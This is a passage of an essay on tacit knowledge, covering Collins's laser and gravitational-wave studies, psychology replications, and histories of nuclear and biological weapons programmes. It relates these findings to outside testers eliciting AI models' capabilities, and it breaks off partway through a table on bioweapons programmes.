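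Every laboratory that passed on the skill of building a TEA laser had already made one work. Respondents described two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had not built one. Collins generalized from this in his 1985 book *Changing Order*. Feiten quotes the general claim in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, a set of seminar notes on the book: "Skill-like knowledge travels best (or only) through accomplished practitioners." Two failures are too few to show whether "best" or "only" is right. Collins did not study AI testing, but if his finding carries over, a consultant who has read every published elicitation guide but has never elicited anything would make a poor teacher.

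Laboratories sometimes withheld information deliberately. Nobody reported being refused a visit, and nearly everyone claimed to be open to visitors, but some hosts showed only part of their equipment, and others answered every question without volunteering anything. One physicist said that he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". This tactic works because a visitor who doesn't know that the length of a lead matters will not ask about it.

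The universities were especially guarded with each other, largely because they felt they were competing. Grimbledon was far enough ahead to have little to lose, so it became the main source of help in Britain. In eight of the fifteen possible pairs among the other six laboratories, the two laboratories hadn't heard of each other's work on the laser. But ignorance wasn't the main obstacle, because they arranged no new contacts when Collins told them about one another. One laboratory made no attempt to contact another even after he told it about useful progress there. Nearly every laboratory preferred to give information to people who had some to give back. Personal ties also helped, and one North American link began because a physicist had been best man at the wedding of someone at the source laboratory.

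### Measuring how long sapphire rings

Some thirty years after the laser study began, Collins followed a group of physicists at Glasgow who were trying to repeat a Russian measurement. The quantity was the quality factor, or Q, of a sapphire crystal, which indicates how long the crystal goes on vibrating after something sets it ringing. If f is the frequency and A₀ the starting amplitude, the amplitude after time t is

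A(t) = A₀ e^(−πft/Q)

so the time it takes to halve is about 0.22 × Q/f. Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported values of Q up to 4 × 10⁸ at room temperature. Nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 5 × 10⁷. At the frequency of these crystals, about 40,000 vibrations a second, the Russian figure means that the amplitude takes some 37 minutes to halve, and the Western figure means less than five. (Collins mentions ringing times of tens of years, which doesn't fit these numbers.)

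The result mattered to people designing detectors for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts, because a mirror with a high Q adds less noise to the detector. Western physicists first matched the Russian measurements in the summer of 1999, about twenty years after they were made. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Glasgow and Perth in Western Australia had tried for only some of those years.

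To measure Q, the experimenter hangs the crystal from a loop of thread in a vacuum, sets it vibrating, and records how quickly the vibration dies away. Almost every mistake makes the measured Q too low, because energy can leak into the thread, the clamp that holds it or the remaining air, but hardly anything can accidentally add energy at exactly the right frequency. A high reading was therefore fairly good evidence that the experimenter was skilled. Western physicists still had grounds for doubt, because the Russians might have had special crystals and had let people think that those crystals came from military work.

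In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. Checkhov came back a year later with another crystal, and after a 90-hour week of work they measured a Q above 10⁸. An American-grown crystal gave a similar result, so the Russian crystals weren't the explanation. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

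Checkhov's working habits differed from Glasgow's in several ways.

| Part of the experiment | Glasgow's earlier practice | Checkhov's practice |
|---|---|---|
| Pumping out the air | About two and a half hours before every run | About half that time, with the best vacuum saved for the final measurement |
| Length of the thread | Similar to the suspensions planned for full-size detectors | As short as possible, which made it less likely that the thread would vibrate in step with the crystal |
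| Material | Steel piano wire | Fine Chinese silk, with polished tungsten for a final measurement |
| Grease on the thread | Apiezon, a laboratory grease | Pork fat, or grease from the bridge of his nose or behind his ear |
| Deciding that a reading is final | After several runs in a morning gave the same Q | After days of very small adjustments |

Anyone could write these differences down, as Collins did, and parts of them were already in print. A book by Braginsky and two colleagues recommended a fatty film, "e.g., pork fat", where the thread touches the crystal. It also showed a crystal on a very short thread, but Collins thinks a reader could easily take the drawing as schematic. Readers had no way to tell which details to take literally. Collins sorts what passed between Moscow and Glasgow by his 2001 list and finds no uncognised knowledge in it.

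The amount of grease is a harder case, because nobody had words for it. Too much let the crystal wobble, and too little made the thread stick and slip. A Glasgow physicist told Collins that he could judge the amount by looking at the band of grease left on the crystal, and that on one run there hadn't been quite enough. But he gave this explanation after seeing a slightly low reading, so it isn't strong evidence that he could have predicted one.

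The visits also persuaded the Glasgow group to keep going. After a few days in Moscow they believed the Russian results, although they had not seen anyone measure a high Q there. Checkhov left them a crystal that was supposed to be very good, but in three weeks of trying twenty different suspensions they measured no Q above about 2 × 10⁷. When they wrote to him, he replied that he had checked the Moscow notebooks and the crystal was not as good as he had said. The group's leader still trusted him, telling Collins that the readings improved when Checkhov adjusted the apparatus and that he was right when he warned that a change would make them worse.

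That was a sensible reason to trust Checkhov's skill with the apparatus, but weaker evidence for the Moscow figures, because the group would probably have persisted just as long if the figures had been wrong. Collins argues that nobody can check a difficult result without this kind of persistence, so trust comes before successful repetition as well as after it. It was also possible to succeed without personal contact. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently repeated the Russian results, using tungsten wire.

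### When nobody agrees what success looks like

The builders of a TEA laser could tell whether they had succeeded, because a working one produced a beam strong enough to make the laboratory wall smoke. Collins had planned to compare the laser builders with physicists who were building the first gravitational-wave detectors. He told Physics Today that in 1972, after the interviews, he realised the comparison would not work. He had no way of telling which detectors worked, and the physicists themselves disagreed about it.

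Joseph Weber, at the University of Maryland, had hung a large aluminium bar and fitted it with crystals that turned its vibrations into electrical signals. In 1969 he claimed to be detecting about seven bursts of gravitational waves a day. That rate implied so much radiation that the universe should have been burning itself out, and other physicists were sceptical. Six other experiments found nothing. Feiten recounts that Weber criticised all six, but that physicists who thought he was wrong also criticised five of them.

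This dispute led Collins to the experimenter's regress. Physicists couldn't tell whether a good detector should record a signal without knowing whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth, and they could find that out only by using a good detector. Repeating the experiment didn't settle the question, because each side could say the other had done it badly. A low score on a dangerous-capability test leaves a similar doubt about whether the tester was skilled enough to elicit what the model can do.

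Collins asked the physicists how they decided whose work to believe. They mentioned the experimenter's reputation, the prestige and size of his university, his nationality, his past failures and the way he presented his results. Collins concluded that no scientific criteria could settle the question. Feiten objects that this doesn't follow, since scientists may use gossip about a rival even when better criteria are available. The objection seems right, because the interviews show what physicists relied on at the time, and the evidence may have supported a firmer judgment.

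Calibration, which means feeding a known signal into an instrument to see whether it responds, offers a possible way out. Some of Weber's critics gave their bars small electrostatic pulses and eventually persuaded him to do the same. Their detectors turned out to be at least as sensitive as his. Collins argues in a note on the episode that this need not have settled the matter, because Weber could have denied that an electrostatic pulse, which acts on one end of the bar, resembles a gravitational wave, which acts on all of it. Because of this worry, another physicist calibrated his detector with the gravitational pull of a small rotating bar, but Collins thinks Weber could have rejected that too.

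Collins is right that calibration can't logically force anyone to concede, but it makes dissent harder to defend, because a dissenter must then explain how the known signal differs from the unknown one and why the difference matters. The historian of physics Allan Franklin criticised Collins's account in a 1994 article on how to avoid the regress. Collins replied that he had not argued that Weber's critics were irrational or that replication is impossible, as Franklin seemed to think.

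By 1975 most physicists accepted that Weber was wrong. Collins gives much of the credit to one especially forceful critic, whose group said that an ordinary report of finding nothing "would have just sunk without trace". The regress eventually ended. After physicists detected gravitational waves in 2015 and nearly all their colleagues accepted the result, Collins (2016), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, wrote that physicists could now judge the competence of experiments by their outcomes. Later detectors therefore have a test of whether they work, something like the laser builders' smoking wall.

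### How much these cases can prove

The samples are small. Collins's laser study covered seven British laboratories and their North American sources, and the sapphire study followed mainly one group. For the gravitational-wave dispute, he did eight interviews in 1972 and fourteen more in 1975 and 1976, as he records in *The book, the author, the community and expertise* (2016). The small sample matters less for the laser study, because the three checks suggest that Collins had found nearly every British group in the field. A bigger problem is that he doesn't say exactly how many groups tried to build a laser from print alone, only that there were several. If there were five, and each had an independent 45% chance of success, all five would still fail about one time in twenty.

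Collins also chose a favourable case, as he acknowledged. TEA lasers were so new that physicists could not have picked up the relevant skills during their training, and much of the knowledge took the form of visible equipment. He expected an established or theoretical field to make a less convincing demonstration. Elicitation methods are also new and change quickly, so the laser is a better comparison than an older technique would be, but writing a prompt does not involve building physical equipment.

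Secrecy, rivalry and tacit skill are hard to separate as barriers because a visit can overcome all three. A host who keeps quiet about an important detail looks the same to a visitor as one who doesn't know it matters. Collins discovered the tactic of answering questions without volunteering information only through close technical questioning, so some of what looked like ignorance in his other interviews may have been reticence too.

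The electrode case involved at least two of these causes. The source laboratory seems to have honestly overestimated the accuracy needed, and competition then kept the struggling group from learning another British laboratory's easier method. The sapphire study gives better evidence that secrecy was not the only obstacle, because Checkhov worked openly beside the Glasgow group for a week in 1998 and they still failed. But most of what they eventually learned from him could be described. Both studies support the view that newcomers to a difficult technique need contact with someone who has mastered it, but give much less support to the stronger view that no document could have replaced that contact.

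### Fuller protocols in psychology

Since these studies, some sciences have tried hard to write everything down. Psychology began after researchers failed to reproduce several well-known results in the early 2010s. In *Replication After Collins*, Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2025) examined 16 Dutch-funded replication projects, mostly in psychology. They interviewed the leaders of all 16 and about 20 other researchers, and observed work in six projects. The funder required each team to repeat an important earlier study as exactly as possible.

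Many of the researchers expected simply to follow instructions. One had all the original tasks in a computer program and thought she only needed to transfer them to a newer version. But papers and protocols turned out to be vague, and many teams had to consult the original authors. A researcher repeating a brain-imaging study thought the original paper was good and unusually detailed, but said her team could not have replicated the analysis at all without talking to the authors. This case is closer to elicitation than rebuilding a laser is, because the work was mostly running data through software.

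Newer protocols had the same weakness. A laboratory manager who worked on replications across several laboratories still had to contact the people who had written the protocols, and once arranged a video call to go through one with them. Another researcher asked her own students to repeat some of her earlier studies, and they usually couldn't. Emails and calls were often enough to answer the questions about protocols, though, and no one needed to spend months in another laboratory. This suggests that the missing knowledge was mostly relational.

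Other parts of the work took practice. In one experiment, a research assistant had to be strict and cold so that the participants would feel stressed. She learned this by copying her supervisor and practising. The supervisor also liked trainees to go through the experiment as participants. A researcher training an assistant to use an eye tracker told her to practise on a roommate and get "a feeling for it". None of this proves that the training improved the results, because Brenninkmeijer and colleagues did not compare teams with and without it.

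Written plans did more to limit the experimenter's regress. Many teams pre-registered their studies, recording in advance what they would do and what would count as a successful replication. Some also sent the plan to the original authors, who could then object to it. Most of the arguing therefore took place before the data came in. In one project, the original study had reported that 98% of participants behaved as predicted, and the team debated whether to require 50% or 75% for a successful replication. They settled on 75%, partly because they thought reviewers would find 50% too lenient.

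Agreement in advance did not prevent every later dispute. In one project run in several laboratories, the results met the registered criteria in most but not all. Some team members decided afterwards that the criteria had been too strict, because participants had behaved much as they had in the original study. Another insisted that the team report what the registered rule implied. Everyone accepted the data, but they argued for a long time about how to word the publication.

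Researchers may also keep a theory after a replication fails. A post on the blog Trial and Error points out that the original researchers can blame the measuring instrument or some other assumption instead. The Dutch replicators seldom said what a failure meant for the theory they had tested. One of them, whose team could not reproduce an effect that clinicians often see in psychiatric patients, was still sure the effect was real and concluded that the team just couldn't show it in the laboratory.

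## Nuclear weapons programmes and the loss of design skill

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that much of the skill of designing nuclear weapons exists only in the people who practise it. If design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, they argued, the world would, in an important but qualified sense, have uninvented nuclear weapons. Their argument conflicts with the economists' suggestion that skills stay unwritten only because writing them down costs too much. The laser builders had small budgets, but a government that wants an atomic bomb can hire thousands of people and pay for any manual they ask for. If cost were the only obstacle, bomb designers should have written their skills down long ago.

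Uninvention would leave the drawings and textbooks in libraries, but after a gap of perhaps two generations, anyone who wanted to build a bomb from them would have to rediscover much of what the original designers had learned by doing. Some archaeologists believe they have recovered the lost skill of making Stone Age flint tools in this way, though they can't be sure their method is the ancient one. Most defence experts thought the bomb could not be uninvented. One group of American scholars compared the discovery of nuclear weapons to the discovery of fire, which nobody can undo.

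The two sociologists detail their evidence in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. The evidence comes from the history of the first weapons laboratory, interviews with designers, and the record of later programmes. They say it strongly suggests a role for tacit knowledge but is not conclusive.

### Los Alamos, from a few dozen people to 3,000

When the Los Alamos laboratory opened in New Mexico in 1943, physicists already had the basic idea of an atomic bomb and most of the nuclear physics. Robert Serber summarised this knowledge for the first recruits in five lectures. The physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join, because he thought it would be "easy and obvious" to put a bomb together once factories had produced enough plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought in 1942 that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems.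 The first plans provided for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries, and Oppenheimer enlarged them only slightly.

Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some of the growth came from the laboratory's decision to purify its own plutonium, but much of it came from practical work that the planners had expected to be simple. The staff had to design one major component that the planners had hoped to buy from the military. The laboratory hired an entomologist and other biologists who were used to handling tiny samples. In 1944 the staff discovered that plutonium from reactors differed from the small laboratory samples they had studied, and they had to abandon one of their two main designs.

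The replacement drew on a branch of physics that most of them knew less well, and at first they approached it too mathematically. Most of their simple physical understanding of the problem reportedly came from conversations with Geoffrey Taylor, a British specialist. They were some of the best physicists in the world and had all the relevant equations, but they still benefited from talking to someone who had worked on such problems for years.

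This history shows that nuclear physics was not enough to build a bomb. It doesn't show that the missing knowledge was tacit, because the metallurgists and engineers who joined the laboratory may have brought explicit knowledge from their own fields. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept this possibility but think the historical record suggests otherwise, though they add that historians had not studied the record with this question in mind. Planners also underestimate large projects of every kind, including mostly routine ones.

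### What the designers told their interviewers

Between 1989 and 1991, MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories, including designers and computing specialists. By then the designers had been simulating explosions on computers for decades. Their programs, which they called codes, typically had between 100,000 and a million lines. If any written instructions could have replaced the designers' experience, these should have, because the laboratories had the fastest computers in the world and could check the codes against real explosions.

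The designers said that even the best computer programs left out major parts of the physics. One of them estimated that the programs accounted for 95% of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only half. Designers considered a prediction "pretty good" if the energy released in the test came within 25% of it. Sometimes a program gave the right answer and nobody knew why.

The designers made up the difference with what they called judgement, a feel for what would work and for which parts of a computer program to trust. One designer had tried to write this knowledge down in a classified textbook but gave up because, he said, "It's too dynamic." His explanation is ambiguous. People often take it as proof that the knowledge couldn't be put into words, but he may have meant that the knowledge changed faster than he could write, in which case the economists could cite him as an example.

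New designers learned by working with senior colleagues, who reviewed their results. Even a physicist from a relevant field took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. The reviews could be harsh. A designer at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached a full nuclear test, and that he had seen men in tears.

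One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another put the late-1980s figure at about seventy. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Dennis says there were only fifty even at the height of the Cold War. The numbers depend on whom each speaker counted as a good designer, but by any of these counts the group was small enough for its members to know one another.

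The factories relied on judgement as well. No specification could list every scratch on a part that would matter, so the plants sent reports of damaged parts to the designers. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers dealt with 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each weapon system. In one manufacturing process, engineers tried several instruments for judging whether a surface was clean, but none did it as well as the human eye.

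The designers had a motive for describing their work this way. Many of them opposed a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests, and if good judgement comes only from testing, a ban would eventually destroy it. They were also defending an occupation under threat, as Lynch's work on who benefits from calling knowledge tacit would suggest. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge either. The computing specialists also did not claim that their programs were sufficient, although saying so would have flattered them, and some gave detailed reasons why the programs were not. This is a fairly good answer, because these people had much less to gain from agreeing with the designers.

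A more serious limitation is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on highly refined weapons, in which a small error could ruin the result. They agreed that the physics of larger, simpler weapons left more room for error. Their testimony is therefore much better evidence about maintaining an advanced arsenal than about building a first bomb.

### Countries that tried to copy the first bomb

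If documents were enough, a country with the plans and the necessary nuclear material should have been able to build a bomb quickly. MacKenzie and Spinardi compared the programmes whose histories they could reconstruct. The table gives their dates and the intervals calculated from them.

| Country | Start of work | First atomic test | Years taken | Further years to a hydrogen bomb | Significant contact with earlier designers | Tried to copy an earlier design |
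|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 7 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 8 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | 3 | No | No |

The Soviet designers came closest to working from documents alone. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, had supplied a detailed diagram and description of the American bomb. When Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, requested 70 people for the first weapons design centre, he was asked why he needed so many. He ended up needing many times that number. Khariton later wrote that Fuchs's information had not greatly reduced the experimental work, because his team had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. He had some reason to stress his colleagues' work over a spy's, but the programme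 did take a year longer than the American one.

The British had both written knowledge and experienced people. More than twenty British scientists, including Fuchs, had worked at Los Alamos, and after the war they helped compile a manual from memory. They hoped it would save them "all the laborious Los Alamos work". But between them they had not worked on every part of the bomb, and knowing what a component should be like was not enough to make it. In 1944, planners had expected a British atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 staff for reactors and weapons together. By 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons.

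The British did not end up producing a copy. They decided that an aircraft should not take off with a fully assembled bomb, and this led them to change the design twice. Because the changes began with a different safety rule, they are weak evidence that the British couldn't have followed the original, though MacKenzie and Spinardi treat the result as a sign that copying is difficult.

The table also shows that Britain, the only country after the United States with significant personal contact of this kind, took longer than the Soviet Union, which had none. This is a problem for the view that personal contact matters most. Resources probably explain the difference. Stalin gave his programme enormous priority, while other parts of the British government resisted releasing skilled staff to the British programme. Contact may have saved the British time that they then lost for other reasons, but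 these dates can't show whether it did.

Chinese designers got little from their Soviet advisers, whom they remembered as "mute monks who would read but not speak". A generation later, according to American officials, China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb it had already tested. The Pakistanis still took several years to master the most difficult part. One American official said that a cookbook design doesn't mean "you can make a cake on the first try". Dennis concludes that the design had little effect on the speed of the Pakistani programme, though he warns that the account is based on news reports.

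The time each country took is a poor measure of how hard its designers found the work. Every programme in the table also had to produce its own nuclear material, which was usually a much larger job than designing the bomb. The workforce that built the American plutonium reactors reached 45,000 at its peak. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore reject any claim that designing a bomb takes a specific number of months.

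### First tests that worked

They acknowledge that some of the evidence counts against their argument. Every country's first test after the American one seems to have succeeded. The Soviet Union, France and China did so without much personal contact with anyone who had designed a working bomb, whereas Collins found nobody who had built a TEA laser without contact with someone who had already built one. Newcomers can evidently do without an experienced teacher if they have the resources to rediscover what the teacher would have shown them.

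They could also learn related skills elsewhere. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that people working in civilian nuclear power or with conventional military explosives acquire much of the practical knowledge a weapons programme needs. Khariton, for example, had studied explosives during the war. Dennis writes that nearly every technically minded man in the United States between the wars had built amateur radios, so the physicists of the 1930s already knew how to solder, find faults and read a circuit diagram.

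Later designers also knew that a bomb was possible. In the early postwar years, many people in France believed that only a superpower could build one. Britain's test in 1952 weakened that belief, and two years later the French government committed to a programme. China's test in 1964 had a similar effect on other developing countries. News of a success gives people a reason to persist when their early attempts fail, even though it doesn't transfer any skill. If the same is true of capability elicitation, an outside tester could benefit just from learning that another team had elicited an ability from a model, because she would have a reason to keep trying after a low score.

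This may partly explain why three of the four countries that followed the United States from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb did so faster than the Americans had. Early American designers had faced serious doubts about whether a hydrogen bomb could work, but later designers did not. The designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed were also more confident that written knowledge was adequate for this step. The two sociologists conclude that tacit knowledge matters more for a country's first atomic bomb than for what comes after it.

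Livermore looks like a better test of whether documents can replace experience, because it shared a country and a government with Los Alamos. It opened in California in September 1952, and staff with the right clearance could read Los Alamos's diagrams and data. Only a small minority of them had worked on weapons design before, and bad feeling between the laboratories made it hard for their staff to work together in person. Livermore's first two tests, in the spring of 1953, failed, and the first was so weak that it left the test tower standing. Its first hydrogen bomb test, in 1954, released less than a tenth of the expected energy. The laboratory had no successful test until March 1955.

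Dennis calls this an excellent example of how hard it is for competent people to build a weapon even with full access to classified documents, but it doesn't show whether the documents were sufficient, because Livermore did not try to build a Los Alamos design from them. Its designers chose to try something new instead, in the hope of making weapons smaller, and experienced designers from Los Alamos might have failed at it too.

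Failure also mattered less to Livermore, because it drew its nuclear material from the national stock. A country that had spent years producing enough material for its first bomb had a strong reason to check its work before using that material. This difference probably explains why less experienced teams abroad did better on their first attempts.

### Three physicists and a paper design

In 1964 Livermore began the Nth Country Experiment, which deliberately removed contact with experienced designers. The "Nth country" was whichever country might next acquire nuclear weapons. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* reports that the laboratory chose three physicists with recent doctorates because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons. They could use only unclassified information. According to declassified papers, the aim was to find out whether "a few capable physicists" in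 this position could produce a credible weapon design.

By the time the experiment ended in 1967, the participants had produced a bomb design. Weapons experts reportedly thought it would have worked. This is strong evidence that designing a basic bomb on paper did not require tacit knowledge passed on by earlier designers. The result also agrees with reports that undergraduates at Princeton and MIT had drafted roughly feasible designs from unclassified documents.

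The three physicists did not have to make anything, however. Most of the difficulties that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe, at Los Alamos and in every later programme whose details they knew, came when people tried to turn a design into an object. The physicists' years of scientific training had also given them a good deal of tacit knowledge. And it took Livermore's experts to judge whether the design was credible. A small country would have had no such experts and could have found out only by building the bomb.

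An outside tester is in a similar position if she reads the published literature and writes a sensible plan for eliciting an AI model's abilities. The plan shows that she understands the subject, but it is much weaker evidence that she would notice what was going wrong when the model did badly.

Experts have disagreed about how hard it is to build a crude nuclear weapon from a design on paper. In the 1970s, Theodore Taylor, who had designed weapons at Los Alamos, argued that anyone who obtained the nuclear material could build one with publicly available knowledge and ordinary equipment. Teller dismissed as a myth the idea that someone could secretly build a nuclear explosive in a garage. Taylor later put his name to a more cautious assessment. It still concluded that a terrorist group with the material could succeed, but that the work was unlikely to go smoothly without people experienced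 in the particular techniques, even though these were clearly described in print. Nobody is known to have tried, so MacKenzie and Spinardi leave open the possibility that there is an easier route.

### Buying the skill in a box

Later users may not need a skill that was once essential. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which biologists use to make many copies of a piece of DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands", who could get the reaction to work when others couldn't. Manufacturers later standardised the method and built it into machines. A biologist today needs training on her laboratory's machine but doesn't need to have studied with Kary Mullis, who invented PCR.

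Particle accelerators followed the same course. Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early accelerator that Ernest Lawrence had invented. But physicists who tried to build one in the 1930s often failed without help from someone he had trained. Even Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists of the time, hired a Berkeley graduate to make sure his would work. Companies can now buy accelerators for industrial use.

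The same process has made parts of weapons work easier. During the war, a team of women, many of them married to Los Alamos scientists, spent weeks doing calculations by hand that a computer now does. By the 1990s, anyone could buy a computer as fast as those the American weapons laboratories had used in the early 1970s. The scaffolds that AI testers share are also black boxes of this sort, and it is hard to tell which skills they replace and which ones their users still need.

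MacKenzie and Spinardi think that Iraq's nuclear programme helps to answer this. It began in the mid-1970s, and inspectors examined it in unusual detail after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had money, a large trained workforce and plenty of computing power. Its scientists had searched the published literature thoroughly, obtained useful computer programs and bought a great deal of specialised equipment from Western companies. Yet after some fifteen years they had not produced a weapon. They had prepared at least five designs, each better than the last in the opinion of an American designer who reviewed them, but could not put any of them into practice.

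The inspectors' findings suggested that the greatest weakness of Iraq's programme was a lack of skilled people. The Iraqis bought equipment but still had to develop much of the technology themselves, using whatever expertise they had in metallurgy, chemistry and electronics.

But a shortage of skill was only one of the programme's problems. An Israeli air raid in 1981 disabled the reactor that may have been meant to supply Iraq's nuclear material, which left Iraq with a harder way of producing it. Governments intercepted some of the equipment it had ordered. The war then ended the programme, and experts disagree about how close it was to success. Iraq's case shows that a well-funded programme can buy many black boxes and still be short of skill, but it doesn't show how much longer the remaining work would have taken or whether better machines would have removed the need for it.

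Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably not stop a weapons programme, but will make it slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on. He thinks the delay is valuable because it gives other governments time to notice and respond. His more modest conclusion fits the evidence better than the claim that nobody can build a bomb without learning from someone who has. MacKenzie and Spinardi say much the same when they compare tacit knowledge to friction.

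### When the testing stops

Uninvention depends on whether people who already have a skill can lose it, whereas the evidence so far concerns people acquiring one. In 1958 the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons for three years. Older designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that as the moratorium went on and some senior staff left, their colleagues relied more on computer programs and became more confident in the results. One recalled that people began to believe the programs were "absolutely true". After testing resumed, an explosion showed that designers had badly underestimated how ageing affected some weapons, which cast doubt on many others.

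The designers had become more confident while they were getting less evidence, which suggests that a group can't rely on its own sense of competence to notice that it has lost skill. The same might happen to AI testers if their methods became outdated without their noticing.

Nuclear tests had also protected designers from the experimenter's regress. A test usually made it clear whether a bomb had failed, even if designers could argue for years about why. Without tests, they have much less evidence for deciding whether to trust a colleague's judgement. When 22 leading current and former members of Los Alamos met in 1993 to discuss the laboratory's future, several worried about this. One predicted that there would be "no shortage of people who are willing to certify untested weapons", especially if the weapons were their own designs.

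Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, has since questioned whether skill disappears in the way that uninvention implies. He argues that it is spread across many specialities and changes rather than vanishes. He calls it transactional knowledge because it depends on how specialists deal with one another as well as on what each designer knows. On this view, when a laboratory stops testing, its staff may lose some old skills but also develop new ones, for instance in simulation and in examining old weapons, and new ways of working with one another.

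Much of MacKenzie and Spinardi's own evidence supports the first part of this. Los Alamos grew because the work needed so many kinds of expertise, and the monthly reports on scratched parts passed between factory workers and designers who each knew things the others didn't. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, also treats weapons as the product of a large system. He argues that a country that wanted to give them up for good would have to unmake the whole system, including its materials and institutions, and that eroding tacit knowledge is only one part of doing so.

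The second part of Sims's reply is reassuring only if the new skills are good enough to do the job of the old ones. During the moratorium of 1958, designers learned to do more with their programs but became worse at recognising when the programs were wrong. It is hard to judge from outside whether today's designers are in a better position, because only a nuclear test would settle the question, and they have given up testing.

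### Fogbank

On a smaller scale, the United States has already lost and recovered the knowledge of how to make one weapons material. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a warhead carried by the US Navy's Trident missiles. The government had last made it in the 1980s, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, needed more of it to refurbish the W76. Engineers and scientists at the agency's plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, tried for several years to make it without success, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*.

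The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in March 2009 that the agency had lost the knowledge of how to make the material. The agency had kept few records, and almost all the staff who understood the process had retired or left. Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts*, which quotes this finding, reports that the refurbishment fell more than a year behind, partly for this reason. A spokesman for the agency, which had more reason than the auditors to play the problem down, told the Los Angeles Times that it had not lost its crucial skills, but admitted that keeping experienced scientists and training new ones was a continuing concern.

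GAO's explanation includes both missing records and missing people, so we can't tell from it whether either alone would have been enough. GAO also criticised the management of the whole project, including its costs and schedule. Someone who favours the economists' account could fairly say that the agency simply failed to pay for proper records when it had the chance.

An account that Los Alamos published later in 2009 makes this harder to maintain. Even after the engineers had reconstructed the old process, the material did not come out right. They eventually found that the process needed an impurity in one of the original ingredients, which modern suppliers' cleaning methods removed. The people who made the material in the 1980s could not have recorded the impurity's importance because they did not know about it, just as the laser builders did not know that the length of their electrical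 lead mattered. The new staff ended up understanding the process better than their predecessors had, much as Sims would expect, but only after they had tried to make the material and failed.

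## Biological weapons programmes and a trial with novices

The United States had to remake Fogbank after a gap of about twenty years. Soviet scientists had a similar difficulty without any gap when they moved production of an anthrax weapon from the Russian institute that had designed it to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The plant received samples and extensive written protocols, but its staff couldn't make the weapon from them. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recounts in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that success took five years. The staff gained the knowledge they lacked only when a team from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the plant's equipment, staff and surroundings took three more years of experiments, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

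The visit is evidence that the designers knew things their protocols left out. The years of adaptation do not show this, because nobody had run the process at Stepnogorsk before, so nobody in Russia could have explained how to make it work there. Living organisms change and react to how people handle them, so people doing biological work probably have to relearn more at each new site than laser builders did. AI testers may have a similar problem with each new model, though Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does not make the comparison.

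### Five programmes and what happened to their experts

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studies weapons proliferation at George Mason University. For her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), she interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists and studied archives, after two years of fieldwork in Kazakhstan. She compares the large American and Soviet programmes with three smaller secret ones, run by Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. She argues that lack of access to expertise is the greatest barrier to making these weapons, but much of her evidence concerns how organisations used expertise they already had.

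The Soviet programme had more money, people and buildings than any of the others. It grew fastest after 1972, when the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons and so had to hide the work. Planners put the facilities far apart and divided projects among teams that secrecy kept separate. Some directors ran innovative laboratories, but their advances did not spread to the rest of the programme. The secret police, the Communist Party and the state trade unions had representatives in every facility. Staff concentrated on following procedure, and some faked results. Stalin's political purges had also removed many competent biologists from the programme.

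American scientists had more freedom but still disappointed the military. Their programme lacked unified management, was reorganised several times and was a low priority for the government. It had no equivalent of General Leslie Groves, who had kept politicians informed and money coming for the atomic bomb, so projects stopped and started. Both countries suffered long delays and repeated failures when they moved work between sites or teams.

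The table sets out the five cases as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and four reviewers of her book describe them in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016).

| Programme | Expertise | Organisation | Biological weapons it produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Ample | Divided management, stop-and-go projects | Tested weapons that did not satisfy the military |
| Soviet Union | Ample, despite the purges | Fragmented, secret, full of political interference | Several, but none based on genetic engineering in its last twenty years |
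| Iraq | Fairly strong at first, then depleted | Violent interference, secrecy, frequent interruptions | None that worked |
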